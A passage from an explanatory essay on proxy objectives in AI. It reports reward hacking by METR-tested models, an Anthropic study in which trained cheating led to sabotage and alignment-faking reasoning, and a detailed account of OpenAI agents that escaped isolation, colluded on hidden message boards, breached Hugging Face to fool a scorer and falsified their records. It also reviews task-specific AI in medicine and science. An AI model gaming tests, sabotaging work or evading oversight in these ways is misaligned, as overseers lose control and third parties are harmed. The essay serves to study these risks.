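Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the ones the model would ordinarily give, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Choosing from 6 answers gives a d of about 1 and an improvement of 0.74. Choosing from 148 gives a d of 2 and the peak improvement of 1, but choosing from 22,000 gives a d of 3 and an improvement of only 0.75, about the same as choosing from 6. An answer can rank first because it is good or because its proxy score is too high, and a wider search finds more of the answers whose scores are most inflated.

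Reward models that were larger or trained on more judgments delayed the fall in the true score. Developers can also stop early if they know where the peak is. Gao and his colleagues could see the peak because they had built the true score themselves, but a company training a chatbot has to keep asking people to judge its answers.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper by Joar Skalse and colleagues, examined whether a proxy could avoid the problem altogether. It calls a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the proxy score while lowering the true one. If the system can mix its possible actions in any proportions, the only unhackable proxies are trivial, such as one that gives everything the same score or ranks all behaviour exactly as the true objective does. If the system can choose only from a finite list of behaviours, useful unhackable proxies do exist.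 The first result proves that loopholes exist in all non-trivial proxies, but not that training will find them or that the consequences would be serious, a question Marklund and colleagues took up in 2026.

A learned reward can also produce behavior that is odd but harmless. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures, OpenAI used their answers to train further models, and several ended up mentioning such creatures excessively. The case shows how a fault in one reward model can spread to later models through their training data. MIRI, which had a different name when Karnofsky declined to recommend it, has long argued that superintelligence would be disastrous, so its choice of cases isn't neutral.

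### Models that can tell they are cheating

The boat had no information that anyone wanted it to race, whereas language models can usually identify what people want from them. One might therefore expect language models to stop exploiting loopholes as they improve.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that the newest AI models raised their scores by altering the tests or the scoring code, or by finding the answer that the grader used to check their work. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, had tried its programming and research tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult. In one task, the goal was to make a program faster. OpenAI's model o3 found the answer that the grader had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

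o3's rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the set-up. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs on a group of tasks where o3 could see how the scoring worked, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on a larger group where it mostly could not.

METR also asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. This is a small, real example of the behaviour of Häggström's Go player, which could recognise that something was bad and do it anyway. It also makes a chatbot's ability to explain why killing the patients is not a cure less reassuring, since a model can give the right explanation and then act differently.

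Asking the model not to cheat did not reliably help. In a comparison of prompts that MIRI includes in its survey, the model cheated in 80% of runs with the original wording and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. The difference could be chance if the number of runs was small, so it is safer to conclude that the instruction had little effect than that it increased cheating.

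### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Cheating on a programming test does little damage by itself, but learning to cheat could change how a model behaves elsewhere. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They took a model that had not yet had its final training and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program quit early with the signal for success. They then trained it by trial and error on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

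The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point, it began doing worse on tests of different behaviour, for which nobody had trained it. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be well behaved. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

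One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model went on cheating, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think the model had learned to associate cheating with being a bad actor in general, and that the new instruction broke the association.

The experiment was partly contrived, because the researchers supplied the methods of cheating and picked the vulnerable tasks. It therefore gives little evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. But nobody taught the model to sabotage anything, so that part of the result is hard to dismiss. Carlsmith had expected testing to reveal many problems before a system went into use. In this experiment the problem still appeared in agent tasks after it had disappeared from conversation, so a company that tested only conversation would have missed it.

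### How cheating upset a measurement

By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to make it harder to measure models' abilities. When METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

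According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, to find the length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose the model tries ten tasks that each take a skilled person 16 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on five and fails two. There are three ways of scoring this:

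- If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, so the time horizon is probably shorter than 16 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%, so the horizon is longer.
- If METR discards the cheating runs, the rate is three out of five, or 60%, but it now rests on half as much evidence.

The real results differed in the same way.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
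|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, so the remaining data put almost no upper limit on the estimate. None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure may underrate it. But success by cheating is no evidence that it can do the work. METR considered none of the figures robust and relied instead on other test results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

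METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company. It thought that more serious tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking, would probably have shown up too. It added that a later model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. This seems reasonable, but it makes the evidence hard to interpret, since either more or less misbehaviour could be a bad sign. Only better access to how a company trains and monitors its models could distinguish a model that behaves better from one that hides its misbehaviour.

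METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its report. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the exercise as formal oversight.

### The Hugging Face incident

The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can turn a known vulnerability in a program into a working attack. Each task gives the agent a target program and a vulnerability, which it must use to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

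The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the models' chains of thought (the working text a model produces before it acts). In this account, what the agents "knew" or "believed" means what they wrote in their chains of thought.

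OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared service that supplied software packages. They posted over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 later took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

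Most of the agents that used the message board had tasks that could not be done. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of the named vulnerabilities probably cannot be exploited. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the others.

### What the agents were after

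Early reports, such as Fortune's in July (2026), said the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. OpenAI's August report also describes them as trying to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be scored, so that they could fool the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had not used the named vulnerability.

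Hundreds of agents took part in a real attack on another company to get past that check, but OpenAI had not actually set it up. The agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

An AI classified the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier runs, and labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and the solutions for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. They also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, for much of their analysis, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI's version may therefore be partly right, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test, not to harm Hugging Face.

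Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, and one agent vetoed another's plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered that social engineering. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A search of the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

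The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the records contain faked results, all apparently small trials. OpenAI says that no attempt it saw affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately read, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the records OpenAI gave them. Both found that the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and both found little sign of attempts to deceive people.

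### Which limits failed

The agents had clear instructions to use only the named vulnerability and a warning that anything else would fail. They discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it, so better wording would probably not have helped.

The barriers around the agents failed next. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach the shared package service, which did have one and also had flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. The service was meant to deliver software, not messages, but nothing in its design hid one agent's activity from another agent.

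People missed several chances to intervene. In May, during training, an agent that needed a protein database file left a note on the service asking others to upload it, and more agents soon began leaving notes. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

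OpenAI also traced the behaviour to how it had trained the models. One training task required an agent to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent got access to the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the match. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. The objective was therefore unclear in both senses that researchers distinguish. The training reward was misspecified, since it rewarded copied answers, and the models carried what they had learned into a test whose instructions forbade it.

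Other companies had related problems. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Software that one of the models published ran on 15 systems. An agent in a badly configured exercise may mistake a real company for a practice target, which would be a factual error rather than a sign of a wrong goal. That would not explain what OpenAI's agents did, because many of them had written that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards.

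### A security failure?

Many security specialists saw a familiar kind of breach. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) to signals that OpenAI failed to act on. These failures explain why the agents succeeded. A properly isolated test would have contained them whatever they were trying to do, and someone who understood the 27 June alert could have stopped the events two weeks before the breach. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

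But poor security doesn't explain why the agents tried. Ordinary software with the same access to a faulty service would have gone on installing packages. Blaming poor security is also less reassuring than it seems, because every large organisation has flaws it doesn't know about, and the agents were good at finding them. Companies have less practice defending themselves against their own tools than against outsiders who behave like this.

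### A product of the test?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The models were also working on hacking tasks without the usual safeguards, and some had far more computing time than customers can buy. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that customers get, and in preliminary experiments the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level.

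This is the best evidence on the optimistic side, and it fits with customers' agents not having done anything on this scale. But it comes from the company with the most to gain from it, and "could fall" describes the better results, not necessarily the typical one. A hundredfold reduction may also still leave many attacks. Suppose 5% of agents with impossible tasks attack something when they run without safeguards, and 0.05% do when they run with them. If customers set 100,000 impossible tasks a day, agents would still attempt 50 attacks a day, though monitoring might stop most of them.

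Impossible tasks also occur outside ExploitGym. The first agents to misuse the package service in May had a spreadsheet task with links they couldn't open and a task that needed a missing file, both everyday office problems. METR's programming tasks weren't hacking exercises either. The ExploitGym test didn't create the behaviour, but it made it much more frequent and more harmful.

### A warning?

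One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. A reader suggested, as a simpler alternative, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. But this explanation is close to Omohundro's argument that the same means are useful for many goals.

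Some details fit Omohundro's argument well. Of the 100 agents whose motives the AI classified, 66 had a general interest in getting credentials or shared computing resources. These are useful for almost any goal, but passing one programming test doesn't obviously require them. The incident also fits Wiener's point about speed, since the agents went from their first foothold in Hugging Face's systems to widespread access in about a day, while OpenAI still didn't know anything had happened.

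Omohundro expected agents to protect themselves, but these agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, to gather information for the others. One reasoned that sacrifice was rational because its own chances were already close to zero. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents in certain settings, which may explain this behavior better than any general theory of goals. The behavior is not very reassuring, because a group may be harder to stop if its members will sacrifice themselves for a shared aim.

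The incident also fell far short of the catastrophe that Carlsmith and Bengio describe. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they did not try to keep running after it. Many of them stopped on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and the attack then faded. Hugging Face shut out the rest by revoking their access. The incident is therefore strong evidence for the early steps of the risk argument, that training can produce agents which knowingly pursue a proxy against their instructions and gather resources while doing so, but weak evidence for the later steps, in which such agents become too capable for people to stop.

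It also leaves the cause only partly explained. OpenAI showed that cheating became more common during training, but its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded how the behaviour arose and whether the planned remedies would work. Shortly before the agreement, METR had called for investigations into these questions and, The Decoder reports, acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months. OpenAI now plans to penalise cheating in training. If its next models appear to cheat less, outsiders will need those investigations to tell whether the models have stopped or become better at hiding it.

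## 2018 to 2026: what task-specific AI has delivered, and where it has failed

OpenAI's agents had broad abilities and the freedom to use them. Advocates of task-specific AI say it can deliver useful results now without either. Announcements are poor evidence for that claim, since a system can be very accurate and still change little. Researchers have gathered better evidence by measuring what happened once people started using these systems.

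### Protein structures

AlphaFold uses a protein's sequence and related sequences from other organisms to predict the position of each atom, and it gives a confidence score. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) trained it mainly to minimise the distance between its predicted positions and those found by experiment.

A regular competition tests programs that predict protein structures on structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that the winning teams' average score rarely exceeded 40 out of 100 up to 2016. AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and its second version averaged nearly 90 in 2020, about the level that the assessors treated as equal to an experiment. Measuring one structure can take months or years and cost $100,000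 or more. DeepMind put 365,000 predictions online for free in July 2021 and had released more than 200 million a year later.

Hill and Stein found that laboratories kept publishing measured protein structures at almost the same rate even after AlphaFold's release. One reason is that the predictions aren't a full substitute for measurement. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of around 100 structures in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were in the wrong place. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape it takes when a drug is attached.

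Scientists use the predictions to speed up experiments instead. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work out the protein's structure from the resulting pattern, which is easier if they can start from a similar structure. For proteins with no similar structure on record, the share of teams working this way rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold's release, from just under half.

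Hill and Stein also compared proteins whose structures AlphaFold had revealed for the first time with proteins whose structures laboratories had already solved. Basic research on the first group grew by 15% to 40% relative to the second. In one case, biologists studying zebrafish used the predicted structure of a little-known sperm protein to work out how sperm might attach to the egg, then confirmed the idea by experiment. But the comparison is relative, so it can't show whether biology as a whole sped up. Scientists may simply have moved from familiar proteins to neglected ones, which could still be valuable.

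In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that researchers who build on AlphaFold submit 45% to 49% more experimental structures than a comparison group, but publish only 2.5% more papers. They say they can't establish that AlphaFold caused the difference, because productive researchers may be quicker to adopt new tools. Google DeepMind supported the study, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in Science*, and cites the rise in structures as evidence of AlphaFold's impact (Google DeepMind, 2025). If AlphaFold had raised structure submissions by 47% for a fifth of researchers, the total would have risen by about 9%, but Hill and Stein found at most a slight rise.

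Neither study shows much effect on medicine so far. Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug research on the newly revealed proteins in the three years after the release. Their data are noisy, and drug companies keep much of this work private, so they could have missed some increase. Still, knowing a protein's shape is an early step towards a drug, and the later steps take as long as before.

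### Breast screening

The best evidence of benefit to patients comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned women either to this double reading or to reading with the help of a program called Transpara. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a neural network that sorts examinations by risk and supports the radiologist's decision. Transpara takes in the images and returns a score from 1 to 10. Developers train such programs on past mammograms to minimise errors in telling those with cancer from those without.

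In the trial, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. If one examination in ten scores 10, 1,000 examinations need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a fall of 45%, which is close to the actual fall of 44%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the trial's interim results for 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.1 without it, a difference that could just about have been due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in the later analysis the rate was 29% higher with the program (6.4 per 1,000, compared with 5.0 without it), with no significant rise in false alarms.

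Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. If the extra tumours found with AI were all harmless, this number would not be expected to fall. In the final results it was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was worse than double reading by more than a fixed margin, and a larger trial would be needed to show that it was better. Screening with AI did catch a significantly larger share of all cancers, by 6.7 percentage points, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, the same share as double reading.

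This is a good result, since radiologists are scarce and the programme needed little more than half as many readings. But it comes from one trial of one program in one country, as *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out, and no trial has yet shown an effect on deaths. Upgrades may not help with interval cancers, the ones that screening misses, where help is most needed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara on past examinations. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers.

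### Weather forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model, AIFS, as a full part of its service since 25 February 2025. AIFS takes in temperature, wind, humidity and pressure around the globe and predicts the same quantities six hours ahead, along with others such as rain and cloud (*MAUSAM*, 2025). Each prediction is used to make the next, and 40 steps give a ten-day forecast. A conventional model calculates the physics of the atmosphere at each step, whereas AIFS has learned from decades of records how one state tends to follow another.

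A ten-day forecast takes minutes and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2025). *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (April 2026) reported that an extended version of AIFS predicted wave heights with about 10% less error than ECMWF's operational wave model. With that improvement, a five-day wave forecast is about as good as the old four-day one.

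ECMWF trained the main version of AIFS to minimise the squared error of its forecasts, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). This is a reasonable proxy for a good forecast, but it is known to favour the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm has an even chance of hitting a harbour with winds of 100 km/h or passing by and leaving winds of 20 km/h, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 60 km/h. That wind will not occur in either case, and forecasting it may not prompt anybody to tie up the boats. Since July 2025, ECMWF has also run a version that produces 51 forecasts, which can show both possibilities.

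AIFS runs beside the older physics-based model, which remains the backbone of the service. The new model outperforms the older one but depends on it, because Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS*, trained the new model on records that the centre had produced by combining observations with its physics-based model.

### A drug for scarred lungs

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how the drug's developers used one AI system to identify a protein, TNIK, that seemed to drive the scarring, and another to generate molecules that would block it. The second system was given the structure of part of the protein and had to generate molecules that fit the protein's binding site, using good fit as a proxy for a drug that works. The developers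 went from choosing the protein to naming a candidate for preclinical testing in about 18 months.

The drug then went through a phase 2a trial, an early test in patients. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the trial involved 71 people in China, divided equally between three dosing schedules and a placebo for 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the volume of air patients could breathe out rose by 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

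A difference of about 119 mL would matter to these patients, but each group had only about 18 people. If the change varies between patients with a standard deviation of 200 mL, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −12 to +249 mL, so the data would be consistent with no benefit. Choosing the best of three schedules after the trial also makes an effect look larger than it is. The result therefore justifies little more than a bigger trial.

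Even a successful drug would be weak evidence for the method, because one success doesn't show how often AI-designed molecules fail, or how chemists would have done with the same protein and budget. Drug discovery also lacks the data on past results that the other three cases have. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* attributes AlphaFold's success to a problem that was holding up its field, had a huge number of possible answers and came with training data. Forecasters and radiologists also have large archives of past cases with known outcomes, but a drug designer has to wait years to learn whether a molecule helps patients. Wiener saw this difficulty in any work without a clear test of success.

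### The wrong proxy for need

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so many systems use software to choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used program, with access to its inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

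The program took in a year of insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, and returned a risk score. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The program predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a program that predicts costs accurately will rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty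 getting to a clinic, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

To measure the effect, they simulated a fairer selection by replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This figure shows the size of the gap, and better software would not necessarily close it. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group in the model that predicted costs and 26.7% in the one that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions, which is nearly double but still far below 46.5%.

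Doctors had the final say on who joined and might have corrected the error, but they changed the program's ranked list very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a new version, changing only what the program was trained to predict. The new version predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

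### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. The Epic Sepsis Model uses data from a patient's electronic record to calculate a risk score that can trigger an alarm. Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

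Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan from 2018 and 2019. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. They found 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed*.

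Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. It set off alarms for nearly a fifth of all patients (MedCity News, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospital stays, so for every 1,000 stays, the model caught about 23 of roughly 70 sepsis cases while sounding around 180 alarms. Roughly seven in eight alarms were false, and staff who hear that many false alarms may stop paying attention to the real ones.

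Epic disputed the findings, and the dispute was partly about its use of billing codes as a proxy for sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who accepted that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but considered this definition of sepsis too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients. Hospitals record billing codes to get paid, and the codes are a poor guide to when a patient fell ill.

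### Doctors who come to rely on the tool

A program that works well can still cause a problem if people lose the skill to work without it. In colonoscopy, AI highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while the doctor examines the bowel. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 done before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the 648 done afterwards.

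The true drop in detection could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*. The study compared two periods of a few months and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it weakens one of the main safeguards of tool AI, a user who can tell when the tool is wrong. Karnofsky's case depends on such a user, and these doctors may have become worse at spotting errors within months.

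### What a single purpose does for safety

The cost program did a lot of damage even though it only ranked patients, but it could do only one kind of damage. It could not conceal its scores, copy itself to another hospital or resist correction, and the repair was simple once the developer understood the fault. By contrast, OpenAI's agents, which had a similarly flawed objective, broke into another company. Restricting a tool to a narrow task does less to limit how many people it affects. By industry estimates, American health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The restriction also does not control what people do with a correct answer. People could misuse models that design molecules to design harmful ones. Safety concerns also led DeepMind to leave viral proteins out of its public database, according to Hill and Stein.

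A single purpose also makes a system easier to test. Wong and colleagues could check the sepsis model against one hospital's records because it predicted only sepsis, and the records showed which patients had developed it. Nobody could test an agent told to cure cancer this simply, because no records show which of its possible actions would be right.

But a test can only detect a wrong objective if it measures something other than that objective. The cost program passed the industry's usual accuracy test, which measured how well it predicted costs, but a perfect predictor of costs would have been just as unfair. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the program's scores with how ill the patients were.

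## 2020 to 2026: specialised systems compared with generalist models

Researchers usually judged the screening program, the sepsis alarm and the weather model against people or older software. Since about 2020, such systems have also competed with generalist models, which can attempt tasks in medicine and finance without being built for either. If generalists do these jobs better, companies have less reason to build task-specific AI, even if it is safer.

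### The case for specialising

Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, make the fullest recent argument that specialised systems will outperform generalist models. Part of their argument rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. According to the theorem, no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A method does well on one kind of problem by making assumptions that suit that kind, and those assumptions make it less accurate on others.

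Two tasks can also interfere with each other when one model learns both. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. It can reach zero error if it is trained on either task alone, but when it is trained on both, its total error is lowest at w = 0, where its error on each task is 1. Researchers call this negative transfer. A second adjustable number would remove the conflict, so interference matters most when a model is small relative to the range of tasks it has to learn.

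Many large models now send each piece of text through only some of their parts. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an admission that even generalists have to specialise internally. They may be right, but the parts don't seem to correspond to subjects. In 2024 the French company Mistral looked for a division by topic in its Mixtral model and found no obvious one. Customers also still buy the whole model as a single general-purpose system.

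Their last argument is that computing power is finite, so whatever is used for law is not available for proteins, and dividing it among infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. They conclude that protein folding and laundry folding should be left to separate AI systems.

In place of general AI, they propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would qualify if it could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills, because nobody can test an endless list of skills.

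Speed of learning is worth measuring, but it doesn't give a single score. If one system learns chess in an hour and contract law in ten, and another takes five hours for each, their ranking depends on how much each skill matters, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide that. Their goal is also further from task-specific AI than the word "specialisation" suggests, because a system that could quickly learn anything people can do would have very broad abilities, even if it used them one at a time.

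### Does the theorem apply to real problems?

Suppose a program has to learn whether each of 30 possible blood-test results means "sick" or "well", and has seen the answers for ten. There are about a million ways to label the other 20. If all of them are equally likely, half of them label any given new result "sick", whatever the first ten showed, so no method can beat a coin toss. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) identifies the assumption that all labellings are equally likely as the flaw in using the no-free-lunch theorem to argue for work on specific domains, because it makes the training data worthless by definition.

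The assumption counts against specialised systems as much as generalist ones. If every pairing of protein sequences with shapes were equally likely, AlphaFold would do no better than guessing. So the averaged theorem can't be a reason to prefer AlphaFold to a generalist model.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain why real problems differ from random ones. They measure how simple a data set is by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Almost all random data sets are about as long as their shortest program, and at most one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Real data sets can be shortened a great deal because they contain patterns, and neural networks tend to favour simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues also turned tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into images, gave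 them to networks designed for photographs, and could still prove that what the networks learned would carry over to new cases.

This shows that one kind of network can learn many subjects when trained on each separately, but not that a single trained model can match specialists at all of them. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) gives a stricter version of the theorem that doesn't rely on averaging. It shows that for any learner, someone could build another that learns everything the first can and one more pattern, though that pattern may be one nobody needs.

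In December 2025, after LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence on a podcast, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning, but argued that a system built like the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They point out that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess by a computer's standards.

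Each side has a valid point, but neither point settles which kind of system to build. A generalist only has to be good at the problems people want solved, not at every computable problem. Only comparisons with specialised systems can show how much accuracy it loses by covering all of those problems.

### The case for one broad model

Tasks can help each other as well as interfere. *Intensive Care as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2024) gives the example of sepsis, which is often fatal, so a model that has learned to predict sepsis has already learned part of predicting death. Such overlap weakens the argument from finite resources, which depends on tasks sharing little or nothing. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 10 units of computing to learn, and 8 of those units go on things all ten have in common, such as reading English. Ten specialists would need 100 units, while one generalist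 would need 8 + 10 × 2 = 28, leaving 72 for improving it.

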